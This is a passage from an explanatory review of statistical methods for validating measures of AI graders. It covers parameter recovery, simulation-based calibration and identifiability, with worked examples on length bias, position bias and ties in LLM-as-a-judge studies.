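A measure that works has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The intercept is the measure's value for a null grader, and a slope below 1 means the measure understates real differences between graders. The next table gives these and the other statistics for the three designs, with 200 pairs or 400 separate answers.

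| Statistic | Pairs, no ceiling | Separate answers | Pairs, 30% at the top mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of planted and average recovered values | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intercept | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average error at λ = 0.5 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.15 |
| Coverage at λ = 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 58% |
| False-positive rate (λ = 0) | 5% | 99% | 5% |
| Power at λ = 0.2 | 52% | 100% | 39% |

The worst design has the highest power because it flags almost every grader as having a length bias, whether or not it has one. Morris and colleagues advise caution when interpreting the power of any test that flags too many cases where there is no real effect.

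*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) follows the same pattern in a simulation. It set the true accuracy of an AI system to 21 values from 0 to 1 and simulated an AI grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Since this grader also accepts 30% of wrong answers, the share it accepts is on average 0.3 + 0.6 × the true accuracy. This share rises linearly with the true accuracy but equals it only at 0.75. Over 10,000 repeats, intervals around the accepted share almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few of the 21 values. After a correction for the grader's error rates, close to 95% of intervals contained the true accuracy at every value.

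The correlation between planted and recovered values also depends on how widely the planted values are spread. Suppose the measure has no bias and a standard error of 0.1. If the planted values have a standard deviation of 0.5, single estimates correlate with them at about 0.98. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.71, although the measure has not changed. Planting more extreme graders therefore raises the correlation without improving the measure. *Ten simple rules* recommends also plotting recovered values against planted ones, since the plot shows bias and any range where recovery is poor.

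Bias is the average estimate minus the planted value, and it can be tiny even when individual estimates are poor. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) planted a true share of positive cases of 0.5 and tested its method on 10,000 labels from a simulated AI grader plus a small set of human labels. With 25 human labels, the average estimate was off by only 0.0007, but single estimates had a standard deviation of 0.058. With 100 human labels, the standard deviation fell to 0.031. Someone with one real dataset gets only one estimate, so the spread matters more to them than the bias.

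Errors can also cancel across planted values. With the ceiling, the measure reads 0.15 too low at λ = 0.5 and 0.15 too high at λ = −0.5, so the average error is zero. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, reports a real case with a measure of how reliably an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average payoff by its own beliefs and values. In 50 simulated runs, the average error was low, but the estimates were too low for the largest planted values and too high for the smallest. It's therefore safer to report the error at each planted value, or at least the slope.

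Coverage is the share of repeats in which the stated interval contains the planted value. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which ran 1,000 repeats for each combination of settings, writes it as

coverage = (number of repeats with lower limit ≤ planted value ≤ upper limit) ÷ (number of repeats)

Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the planted value, should be close to 95% for 95% intervals. Checking it catches mistakes that don't affect the estimates. For example, a programmer might forget that the difference between two scores contains noise from both, and use a standard deviation of 1 instead of √2. The estimates of λ would still be right on average, but the intervals would be too narrow. They would contain the planted value only about 83% of the time, and the measure would flag 17% of null graders.

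Bias can also cause low coverage, and more data then lowers coverage further because the intervals narrow around the wrong value. With the ceiling and λ = 0.5, coverage falls from 58% with 200 pairs to about 6% with 800. To separate the two causes, Morris and colleagues suggest counting how often the intervals contain the average estimate instead of the planted value. If that figure is close to 95%, the intervals have the right width and bias explains the low coverage.

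Coverage is hard to judge from only a few runs. In Helzner's 50 runs, 45 of the 90% intervals contained the planted value. That matches the target, but it is also compatible with a true coverage anywhere from about 78% to 97%.

Morris and colleagues recommend first counting the runs in which the measure returned no number, for instance because the fitting program didn't settle on an answer, and only then calculating these statistics. Such runs are unlikely to be a random selection, and leaving them out can make the measure look better than it is.

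A measure that estimates several parameters also needs a check for correlations between the recovered values. If the simulator draws severity and length bias independently but the recovered values are correlated, the analysis is trading one off against the other. *Ten simple rules* recommends reporting this correlation, because otherwise someone may find it in real graders and mistake it for a fact about them. In the extreme case, no amount of data can separate the two parameters.

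### Simulation-based calibration

Some measures use Bayesian statistics. They combine the scores with a prior, which is a distribution of how plausible each value of λ is before anyone sees the scores, to get a posterior, which is the corresponding distribution afterwards. The program usually returns the posterior as a set of random draws. Simulation-based calibration tests whether those draws are right on average over the whole prior.

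Suppose the prior for λ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The simulator draws a value to plant from this prior, say 0.37, and generates 200 pairs of scores with that λ. The mean difference happens to be 0.45. The correct posterior then has a mean of about 0.43 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. The program takes 99 draws from this posterior, and about 26 of them fall below 0.37, so the planted value has a rank of about 26. The researcher repeats this 1,000 times, with a new planted value each time, and makes a histogram of the ranks.

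If everything works, the planted value and the 99 posterior draws for a given set of scores all come from the same distribution, so the planted value is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 99. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) describes the check as verifying that the planted value looks like a draw from the posterior.

Cook, Gelman and Rubin introduced a forerunner of this method in 2006, based on the share of the posterior that lies below the planted value. In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (2018), Talts, Betancourt and colleagues replaced this share with the planted value's rank among the draws. The older version treats the share as if it could take any value between 0 and 1, but 99 draws allow only 100 possible values. When Talts and colleagues applied it to a simple regression that their software is known to handle very accurately, it falsely indicated serious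 problems. The new version gave evenly distributed ranks, as expected when the software is accurate.

They recommend about 20 repeats for each bar of the histogram, so 1,000 repeats suit 50 bars, each covering two neighbouring ranks. The shape of an uneven histogram helps to diagnose the fault:

- A hump in the middle means that the posteriors are too wide on average.
- A dip in the middle with high ends means that they are too narrow. The programmer who forgot the second lot of noise would get this shape.
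- A slope means bias. If the posteriors are too high, few draws fall below the planted value and low ranks pile up.
- Spikes at the two ends can mean that successive draws are too similar to one another, which keeping only every tenth draw, for example, may cure.

The histogram doesn't show whether the fault is in the simulator, in the model as the researcher wrote it, or in the algorithm that produces the draws.

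Simulation-based calibration is useful partly because a correct Bayesian measure can score badly on the ordinary recovery statistics. A prior centred on zero pulls estimates towards zero, especially when data are scarce. With only 20 pairs, the estimate is on average 0.71 times the planted λ, almost the same slope as the ceiling produced. The 95% intervals contain the planted value about 98% of the time when λ is 0 but only 85% when λ is 1. Averaged over the prior, however, coverage is exactly 95%, and the ranks are evenly spread. If the slope of 0.7 came from a ceiling that the model ignored, the ranks would pile up at both ends.

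However, the check cannot detect a program that ignores the scores and returns the prior every time. Its ranks would be even, because the planted value came from that prior too. Researchers long regarded this as an inherent limit of the method. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that it comes from ranking only the parameters. They also rank a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood, which is how probable the simulated scores are under a given λ. The planted λ usually makes the scores far more probable than a random draw from the prior does. If the program ignored the scores, the planted value's likelihood would tend to rank near the top, and the histogram would be lopsided.

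The same fault is easier to see in the slope. A program that always returns the prior estimates 0 for every grader, so the slope is zero. This is a good reason to run both kinds of test.

Helzner ran both calibration and recovery tests, and the results differed. In 999 calibration runs, the ranks were evenly distributed for the agent's sensitivity to expected utility, its beliefs and its values. In the recovery runs, only the sensitivity could be estimated with useful precision. The data hardly narrowed down the beliefs and values, but those estimates were still well calibrated because they reflected that uncertainty. Someone who read only the calibration result might have gone on to report a real model's beliefs.

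Averaging over the prior can also hide a problem in the region that matters. If a real grader turns out to have a λ near 0.45, knowing that the program is accurate on average for values between −1 and 1 is of little use. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) propose a version that runs after the real data are in and checks the computation for those data. The original version is still useful beforehand, when the researcher doesn't yet know which values will matter. Both versions test the computation under the assumed model, so neither would reveal that a real grader rewards length in some answers and not in others.

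## When can a planted value not be recovered?

A measure may fail a recovery test because there are too few scores, in which case collecting more of the same kind will fix the problem. It may also fail because two different planted values would produce the same scores, and then no number of scores can show which value was planted.

A parameter is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data, so that enough data could reveal it. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) formally defines a model of choice as identifiable if no two parameter values imply the same probabilities for everything the researcher might observe. A grader's average score doesn't identify severity, because weak answers lower the average just as strict marking does.

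Alsammani (2026) distinguishes structural from practical identifiability in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free measurements would determine it, and practically identifiable if the limited, noisy data at hand do. Collecting more data of the same kind can make a parameter practically identifiable only if it is structurally identifiable.

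Rerunning the recovery test with many more simulated scores helps to tell these problems apart. If the error doesn't shrink, either the parameter is not identifiable or the measure is biased.

### One order or two

*BayesJudge* works through a structural problem in full. In its model, an AI grader compares answers A and B and can pick A, pick B or call a tie. For each pair, θ is the preference for A over B on quality, and τ is how readily the pair produces ties. Each AI grader also has a position bias β, which is positive if it favours whichever answer comes first. When A comes first, the probabilities of the three verdicts are proportional to

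A: e^(θ + β)  tie: e^τ  B: e^(−θ − β)

The log-odds of choosing A over B, written ℓAB for this order, is the logarithm of the first term divided by the third:

ℓAB = (θ + β) − (−θ − β) = 2θ + 2β

Suppose ℓAB is 2.0, meaning the grader picks A in 88% of the verdicts that aren't ties. Then θ + β = 1, but many combinations of preference and bias add up to 1.

| Preference θ | Position bias β | Log-odds of A, with A first | Log-odds of A, with B first |
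|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −4.0 |

The grader with β = 0 prefers A and ignores position. The grader with θ = 0 has no preference between the answers but favours whichever comes first, and the grader with θ = −0.5 prefers B. When A is always first, their verdicts have the same probabilities, so even a million verdicts would not distinguish them.

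Showing B first separates them, because the position bias now works against A while the preference stays the same:

ℓBA = 2θ − 2β

Adding the two equations removes β, and subtracting them removes θ:

θ = (ℓAB + ℓBA) / 4
β = (ℓAB − ℓBA) / 4

If ℓAB = 2.0 and ℓBA = −0.8, then θ = 1.2 / 4 = 0.3 and β = 2.8 / 4 = 0.7. The grader slightly prefers A, and its position bias is more than twice as strong.

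A real grader usually returns a verdict rather than its log-odds, so judging one pair once in each order gives very little information about β. But β is the same for every pair in this model, so evidence about it builds up over many swapped pairs.

Showing each pair only once, in a random order, partly solves the problem. The answers that come first are then no better on average than the others, so a grader that picks the first answer 70% of the time must have a position bias. The size of the bias remains unknown, because a small bias on closely matched pairs and a large one on very unequal pairs can both produce 70%.

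### Ties that a forced choice hides

Suppose a researcher discards ties, the cases in which the grader saw no difference between A and B, and A wins 60% of the remaining verdicts. If there were no ties, the grader preferred A in 60% of all cases and B in 40%. If half the cases were ties, the figures are 30% and 20%. The ratio is the same, so the remaining verdicts are compatible with any share of ties below 100%.

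More often, a grader who sees a tie has to pick something. If graders in that position pick A half the time, then

share recorded as A = share preferring A + 0.5 × share of ties

| Prefers A | Sees a tie | Prefers B | Recorded as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 60% |

A researcher who records 60% for A can conclude only that the share of ties is between 0 and 80%, and even that assumes graders split ties evenly. Letting graders answer "tie" removes the problem.

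Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, prove a similar result for ratings such as whether a comment is toxic. A person who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must pick one, and the ratings can't be used to work out how many people found both reasonable. Even without careless mistakes, the ratings identify what people find reasonable only if there is an option for every case, such as "maybe" for people who accept either answer.

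The missing information can change which AI grader looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five models with human ratings of online comments, in which "not toxic" and "hard to say" counted as one answer. They couldn't tell from the ratings how many of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic", so they had to assume a percentage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet best matched human decisions about which comments to allow when they assumed 20% or less, but Mistral Small did when they assumed 30% or 40%.

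### What BayesJudge recovered

*BayesJudge* tested both results on its 1,000 simulated comparisons. When the human graders could answer "tie", the error in the estimated tie probability disappeared as the number of comparisons grew. When the researchers randomly turned each tie into an A or a B, the estimate was still about 10 percentage points too low after all 1,000. In a similar test for position bias, the estimate of β stayed clearly wrong when the analysis used only one order.

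The simulation describes each human grader with a table of nine probabilities, which give the chance of each reported verdict for each true one. For example, when A is truly better, the expert reports A 90% of the time and the novice only 50%. The distance between the estimated and planted tables (the square root of the summed squared differences) fell from 0.332 to 0.065 for the expert and from 1.136 to 0.054 for the novice. Both final distances correspond to a typical error of about 2 percentage points per entry.

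That accuracy depends partly on the prior, under which people usually report the verdict they believe. The expert's error stayed between 0.064 and 0.075 with various priors of this kind, but ranged from 0.069 to 0.197 with priors that made mistakes likely.

The planted values of β for the two AI graders, given in an appendix to *BayesJudge*, are 0 and 2. The estimates were 0.01 and 1.40, so the one for the biased grader was 30% too low, and its variance kept shrinking as it settled at 1.40. The main text calls this estimate consistent with the simulated design because its positive sign correctly indicates a bias towards the first answer. The result for the unbiased grader is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prior for β is centred on zero.

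The shortfall hardly matters for deciding whether to distrust the grader, but it would make a claim about the size of the bias wrong. Between two equally good answers, a grader with β = 2 picks the first in 98% of its verdicts other than ties, and one with β = 1.4 does so in 94%.

The priors are a more likely cause of the error than non-identifiability, which is ruled out because the analysis used both orders. The priors give θ and β a standard deviation of 1, but the simulator planted a β of 2 and, for 80% of the pairs, values of θ centred on 2 or −2. When θ and β are both 2, preference and bias cancel if B comes first, so the grader is equally likely to pick A or B. The same happens when both are 1.4. If A comes first, the grader picks A more than 99% of the time in either case. The verdicts are therefore relatively weak evidence against the smaller values that the prior favours. *BayesJudge*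 doesn't test this explanation, and its fitting algorithm, which only approximates the correct posterior, may also contribute to the error. Repeating the simulation with wider priors would help to show whether the priors are responsible.

The researchers also applied the model to real AI graders comparing news summaries from the SummEval dataset. The table gives the estimates of β, the chance they imply of picking the second of two equally good summaries (excluding ties), and the number of pairs in which the grader chose the same position both times.

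| AI grader | Estimated β | Implied chance of picking the second | First both times | Second both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 55% | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 76% | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 99% | 1 | 794 |

The counts support the direction of each bias and the order of the three graders, but they don't confirm the sizes of the biases. In simulation, the model underestimated a planted value of 2, and its estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 is further from zero than that.

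The same dataset has human ratings. On held-out verdicts, the model predicted the experts better than a majority vote did (65% correct against 45%), but it did worse than the majority vote on the crowdworkers (42% against 65%).

### Parameters that trade off

Position bias and preference trade off by addition, since raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing. Other parameters trade off by multiplication. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) studies how to train an AI system on the preferences of several experts, some of them unreliable or even adversarial. In its model, the chance that an expert prefers one option depends on

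expert's reliability × difference in value between the options

Doubling every reliability and halving every difference leaves all the products unchanged. So does reversing all the signs, which means that a panel of honest experts produces the same data as a panel of liars with the opposite values. The ratio between two experts' reliabilities is still identifiable, so a recovery test should compare ratios. Comparing the raw reliabilities would show a failure even where the measure had recovered everything in the data.

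Many psychological models have one part for how much a person values each option and another for how randomly the person chooses. In *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020) found strong correlations between the parameters of the two parts in models of risky choice, categorisation and memory. In their simulations, these correlations made the estimates less accurate and real differences between groups harder to detect.

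A trade-off can also affect only part of a parameter's range. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, simulated people who repeatedly choose between two buttons, one of which pays off more often. The simulated person keeps an estimate, starting at 0.5, of the chance that the right-hand button is the one that pays, and updates it after each trial:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

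The outcome is 1 if the trial favoured the right-hand button and 0 if it favoured the left. The person decides on the right-hand button whenever the estimate is above 0.5, but sometimes presses the other one by mistake. The chance of a mistake is called decision noise.

Ostwald and colleagues planted 81 combinations of learning rate and noise and simulated 60 datasets of 300 trials for each. They recovered the noise well throughout, and they recovered learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3 as long as the noise was below 0.4. But when the planted learning rate was above 0.5, its average estimate hardly changed with the planted value and depended mainly on the noise.

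The update rule explains why. With a learning rate of 0.6, the new estimate is at least 0.6 after an outcome of 1 and at most 0.4 after an outcome of 0, whatever the old estimate was. The person therefore always decides on the button that the last trial favoured. The same holds for every learning rate above 0.5, so planted rates of 0.6 and 0.9 produce data with exactly the same probabilities. The average estimate can't depend on which of these rates the experimenter planted, and the noise is the only planted value that can still affect it.

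Among the 16 real participants whose choices this model explained best, the estimated learning rates ran from 0.10 to 0.67. A difference between 0.1 and 0.3 may be meaningful, but one between 0.55 and 0.67 would not be.

### When the prior supplies the answer

A measure can return a sensible number for a parameter that the data don't identify at all. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* examines a common way to correct AI graders for favouring long answers. The method gives every answer its own quality and adds a fixed bonus for being long. Suppose two long answers have qualities 1 and 2, a short one has quality 2, and the bonus is 1. If the long answers instead had qualities 2 and 3 and there were no bonus, the method would predict the same verdicts.

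To test whether the bonus can be estimated from real verdicts, the researchers fixed it at different values, refitted everything else, and recorded how far the log-likelihood dropped. A drop of about 2 units usually means that a value is implausible. In 48 sets of verdicts from four AI graders, the drop was 0.0000 every time, and it was no larger in sets with 26 times as many comparisons.

The software still reported a bonus because its prior assumed that length and quality are unrelated. On a test set where this was true by design, Llama-3.1-8B identified 50% of the five best answers without the correction and 82% with it. On SummEval, where longer summaries tend to get higher human scores, the same kind of correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

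A recovery test can pass for the same reason. If the simulator draws length and quality independently, the prior happens to be right, and the measure will return roughly the planted bonus even though the verdicts contain no information about it. Simulating a correlation between length and quality reveals the problem. When the researchers did this, the correction helped less as the correlation rose, and at about 0.45 it began to make results worse. Changing the prior is another check. If the estimate moves with the prior however much data there is, it comes from the prior.

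### Changing the data

If a parameter isn't identifiable, no estimator can recover it, because the data would look the same whichever value were true. The researcher has to collect a different kind of data. For length bias, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* had AI graders compare short and long versions of the same content, which were designed to be equal in quality. With this design, more data made a wrong value easier to detect. Fixing the length bonus at the wrong value worsened the fit by 10.8 units with 8 pieces of content and by 172.7 with 40.

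Choices between the two buttons are not enough to recover the learning rate, but the researcher could also ask people for their estimates. After one outcome of 1, a person who started at 0.5 would answer 0.8 if their learning rate were 0.6, and 0.95 if it were 0.9.

*Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models of how students learn and forget. It recovers the parameters exactly when the simulated students' practice varies in the right ways, but finds that the standard datasets lack this variation. It recommends scheduling rest periods and blocks of practice on single topics, since more data does not make up for poorly designed data collection.

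Researchers can often find such problems before collecting data. In models like the one for length bias, they can make a table with a row for each planned comparison and a column for each parameter. If one column is a weighted sum of others, the data can't separate those parameters. For 30 answers, the table in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* had 32 columns, of which only 30 were independent. One of the two redundancies is harmless, because adding the same amount to every answer's quality never changes a comparison. The other arises because changes in the answers' qualities can offset a change in the length bias.

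Before collecting new data, it's worth checking whether the measure discards information that the existing data contain. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines how often AI graders reverse their verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. A grader with a steady preference and random errors picks its preferred answer with some probability p each time, so it reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%. A grader that ignores content and picks the answer shown first 88% of the time reverses in about 79% of pairs, as does one that picks the answer shown second 88% of the time. The reversal rate can't distinguish these two graders, but counting how often the answer shown first wins can. A reversal rate below 50% also can't separate random error from mild position bias. Comparing the number of pairs where the answer shown first wins both times with the number where the answer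 shown second does can separate them, because random errors produce as many of one as of the other.

Changing the model can also help when the parameters are identifiable but hard to separate. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues reduced the correlations between parameters by describing random error differently, for example as a constant error rate. If the parameters aren't identifiable, a new assumption may still produce a single answer, but the accuracy of that answer depends on the assumption.

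New designs have drawbacks too. Judging both orders doubles the number of verdicts, and *Who Judges Matters* warns that treating every reversed pair as a draw weakens the measured preference along with the position bias. Where nobody can produce two versions of the same answer, a small set of trusted verdicts can at least show whether a correction helps. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* applied its length correction only if the corrected ranking agreed with such a set at least as well as the uncorrected ranking did. With 10 or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but even with 40, it applied helpful corrections only 59% of the time.

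## What have recovery tests revealed about measures used on language models?

*BayesJudge* estimated a planted position bias of 2 as 1.40. That is accurate enough to show which answer the grader favours, but not to correct its verdicts. Whether a measure passes a recovery test therefore depends on what the researcher wants to use it for. The easiest standard to meet is giving clearly different results for a careful grader and a careless one. Putting all the planted values in the right order is harder, and recovering the values themselves is hardest.

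Three studies of measures for language models each aimed at a different one of these standards. Only one is about graders. The other two are about measuring a model's uncertainty and its representations of words, which also have no known true values in a real model.

### Telling good graders from bad ones

Researchers at IBM use AI graders to score programs that a language model has translated from an old programming language into a modern one. Experts in the old language are scarce, so there are few human scores to check the graders against. Researchers can instead have a grader score two translators, one known to be better, and check whether its scores reflect the difference. In *LaaJMeter*, Amram, Farchi and colleagues (2025) used simulation to find which statistics computed from such scores separate good graders from bad ones.

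Each of their simulated translators is a list of 100 true scores from 0 to 30, one per program, and produces no code. The researchers drew the first list from the scores of one of their real graders. To make a slightly better translator, they randomly moved every score up or down by one point, with upward moves likely enough to raise the average by half a point. Away from the ends of the scale, that means a three in four chance of moving up. Twenty steps up and twenty steps down from the first list gave 41 translators, including the first. Two translators four steps apart (distance 4) differ by 2 points on average.

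The ten simulated graders all score 20 easy programs accurately. The other 80 programs form ten groups of eight, standing for features such as uncommon commands. Grader 1 handles one group badly, Grader 2 handles two badly, and so on up to Grader 10, which handles all ten badly. The scores follow two formulas:

well-handled program: score = true score + small noise
badly handled program: score = true score + group bias + large noise

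The small noise is typically about 1 point and the large noise about 5. The planted parameter is the number of groups the grader handles badly. The table shows the values of three statistics for the best and worst graders.

| Distance between translators | t-test p-value, Grader 1 / Grader 10 | Kendall's τ, Grader 1 / Grader 10 | Ordering test, Grader 1 / Grader 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.48 | 65% / 57% |
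| 2 | 0.00 / 0.13 | 0.78 / 0.48 | 74% / 61% |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.48 | 83% / 68% |
| 10 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.45 | 94% / 80% |

The t-test checks whether the grader gave the better translator a higher average score. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. From distance 5 upwards, every grader had a p-value of 0.00, so Amram and colleagues rejected the t-test as a way to judge graders. The test doesn't separate good graders from bad ones because averaging over 100 programs cancels most of the noise. At distance 5 the translators differ by 2.5 points. If the test pairs the scores program by program, the standard error for Grader 10, the worst grader, is only about 0.7, which is small enough for the test to detect that difference easily.

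The t-test can still separate graders when the translators differ by about one point out of 30. At distance 2, Graders 1 to 5 had p-values below 0.05, while Graders 8 to 10 had values of 0.09 or more. But a researcher would need two translators with a gap of that size, and would have to know that the gap was that size.

Kendall's τ measures how similarly two lists rank the same items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

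Suppose a grader gives three programs 10, 15 and 20 for one translator, and 12, 11 and 25 for the other. Two of the three pairs of programs are in the same order both times and one is reversed, so τ is 1/3. A program that is hard for one translator is usually hard for the other, so an accurate grader should rank the programs similarly both times, while noise makes the two rankings differ. In the simulation, τ depended much more on the grader than on the distance. At distance 1, it fell from 0.79 for Grader 1 to 0.48 for Grader 10. For Grader 1, it fell only from 0.79 to 0.68 between distances 1 and 10.

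Amram and colleagues suggest that a τ of about 0.70 is enough to separate good graders from bad ones, even when the distance is only roughly known, but their results don't support this across the whole range they simulated.

| Distance between translators | Graders with τ of at least 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 to 6 | 1 and 2 |
| 7 to 8 | 1 |
| 9 to 10 | none |

A researcher who happened to pick translators 5 points apart would reject all ten graders, including the one that is accurate on 92 of the 100 programs. A threshold of 0.66 does better on the same figures, always passing Graders 1 and 2 and always failing Graders 5 to 10, but a threshold picked from those figures would need a fresh simulation to test it. No single threshold settles the cases in between, because the same τ of 0.67 came from Grader 4 at distance 1, Grader 3 at distance 4 and Grader 2 at distance 10.

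The ordering test counts the programs on which the grader scores the better translator at least as high as the worse one. The better translator isn't better on every program, so even a grader with no noise would get only about 75% at distance 1. The result also depends heavily on distance. Grader 3 at distance 4 and Grader 10 at distance 10 got nearly the same score (79.7% and 79.9%). Amram and colleagues note this dependence and advise estimating the distance carefully before setting a threshold.

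Group bias doesn't worsen a grader's result on any of the three statistics, because it adds the same amount to both translators' scores on a program. It cancels out of the ordering test and the paired t-test, and it can't make the two rankings that τ compares disagree, because it shifts both in the same way. A grader that took 5 points off every program with an uncommon command, but was otherwise precise, would look excellent. The simulation could not reveal this weakness because every simulated grader with more bias also had more noise.

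A worse case is a grader that bases its scores only on the original program, not the translation. It would give both translators identical scores, so τ would be 1, and the ordering test would return 100% because it counts ties as correct. Only the t-test, which the paper rejects, would detect the problem, by finding no difference at any distance. Such a grader would be easy to add to the simulation, and using τ together with the t-test would guard against it.

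The paper does not report how many simulated runs each figure is based on or how much the results varied between runs. The results therefore show that τ can separate the best graders from the worst, but not how often Grader 4 would rank above Grader 3 by chance.

### Ranking degrees of uncertainty

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, studies when step-by-step reasoning makes a language model's answers worse. The theory is that it does harm when the model is unsure how far to trust its own prior beliefs. Nobody can read this uncertainty off a real model, so Bogdan proposed estimating it from three signals:

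- how much the answers vary when the question is reworded
- how much they vary when the model answers the same wording repeatedly
- how far the model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy

Before using the signals on language models, Bogdan tested them on a simple simulated agent that uses ten imperfect clues to work out which of two states is true. The agent starts with a probability for one of the states but is unsure what that probability should be. Bogdan planted seven values for the variance of this uncertainty, simulated 200 tasks for each, and averaged the signals.

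| Planted variance | Variation across rewordings | Variation across repeats | Confidence gap | Planted ÷ variation across rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 | 0.156 | 14 |
| 0.0061 | 0.00088 | 0.00089 | 0.175 | 7 |
| 0.0119 | 0.00246 | 0.00248 | 0.197 | 5 |
| 0.0227 | 0.00481 | 0.00522 | 0.204 | 5 |
| 0.0500 | 0.00780 | 0.00924 | 0.206 | 6 |
| 0.0833 | 0.00838 | 0.01073 | 0.181 | 10 |
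| 0.1250 | 0.00887 | 0.01010 | 0.143 | 14 |

A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists. The rank correlation with the planted values was 1.00 for variation across rewordings, 0.96 for variation across repeats (where the last two values are swapped), and 0.04 for the confidence gap.

Variation across rewordings puts the planted variances in exactly the right order but underestimates them, by a factor of about fourteen at both ends of the range and about five in the middle. No fixed multiplier can correct this, because multiplying by 14 would fix the ends but turn a planted 0.0227 into 0.067, about three times too high. The measure still meets Bogdan's own standard, which requires only that the signals rise with the planted value on average.

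Even the ranking is less certain than it looks from the correlation of 1.00, which was computed from seven averages of 200 tasks each. The plan was to score individual questions and compare the top quarter with the bottom quarter. Raising the planted variance by half, from 0.0833 to 0.1250, raises the signal by only 6%, and random variation between single questions could easily hide a difference that small. The extremes of the range are much further apart.

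The confidence gap fails the recovery test because it rises to 0.206 and then falls to 0.143 as the planted value increases. Nearly the same gap therefore appears at planted values of 0.0061 and 0.0833. A rank correlation near zero can come from a curve that rises and then falls, as well as from no relationship.

Bogdan argues that the simulation is an unfair test of the confidence gap, because the simulated agent's beliefs are well calibrated by design, while real language models are often overconfident or underconfident. The objection is reasonable, and the obvious next step would be to repeat the test with a badly calibrated simulated agent. Bogdan instead kept the signal and chose to judge it on data from real models. Those data can show whether the confidence gap is related to the other signals or to worse answers, but not whether it tracks the uncertainty it is meant to measure.

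A score combining the two kinds of variation has a rank correlation of 0.96 with the planted values. Adding the failed signal lowers the correlation to 0.75. The paper's abstract describes the score as having all three parts but gives the correlation as above 0.96, which is true only of the two-part version.

A pilot on a real model, Mistral-7B, exposed problems the simulation had left out. Bogdan expected a version of the score to be higher for questions with no settled answer than for ordinary ones, but it averaged 0.37 for the unsettled questions and 0.40 for the ordinary ones. On one unanswerable question, the model replied all 15 times that the answer could not be determined, so its answers didn't vary. On 47 × 83, it gave several different wrong answers. Variation in answers reflected weak arithmetic as well as the kind of uncertainty Bogdan wanted to measure.

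The main study collected 7,875 responses from seven models and found that instructions to reason lowered accuracy on unanswerable questions by an estimated 17.3 percentage points. It did not compute the score, because nobody had collected the confidence ratings that the score's third part requires, and it sorted questions by category instead. The recovery test, including the signal that failed, is therefore not evidence for or against the paper's main finding.

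### Returning the planted number

In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how language models represent words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. A model represents each word in a sentence as a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how much of this list depends on the word, how much on its grammatical class, and how much on the combination of the two, such as "walk" as a verb. They call this last part the interaction.

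An example with one number per word shows how the measure works. Suppose the average is 4 for "walk" as a noun, 8 for "walk" as a verb, and 2 for "run" as either a noun or a verb. The overall average is 4. "Walk" averages 2 above it and "run" 2 below, while verbs average 1 above and nouns 1 below. Adding the effects of word and class predicts 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 8, so the interaction is 1. In the other three cases it is 1 or −1. Squaring each effect and adding up the four cases gives 16 for the word, 4 for the class and 4 for the interaction, so the interaction's share is 4/24, or 17%.

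Squares are never negative, so random error in the averages would produce a positive share even if there were no interaction, just as a measure of severity that ignores signs counts random error as harshness. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the occurrences of each word into two halves, estimate the interaction from each half, and multiply the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their products average out to zero.

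The researchers first planted effects in artificial languages and trained small neural networks on them. Some of these languages contained no interaction. In networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the measure still flagged an interaction in 45% of runs on those languages, when chance should have produced about 5%. Either the measure was producing false positives or the networks were creating interactions that the languages did not contain.

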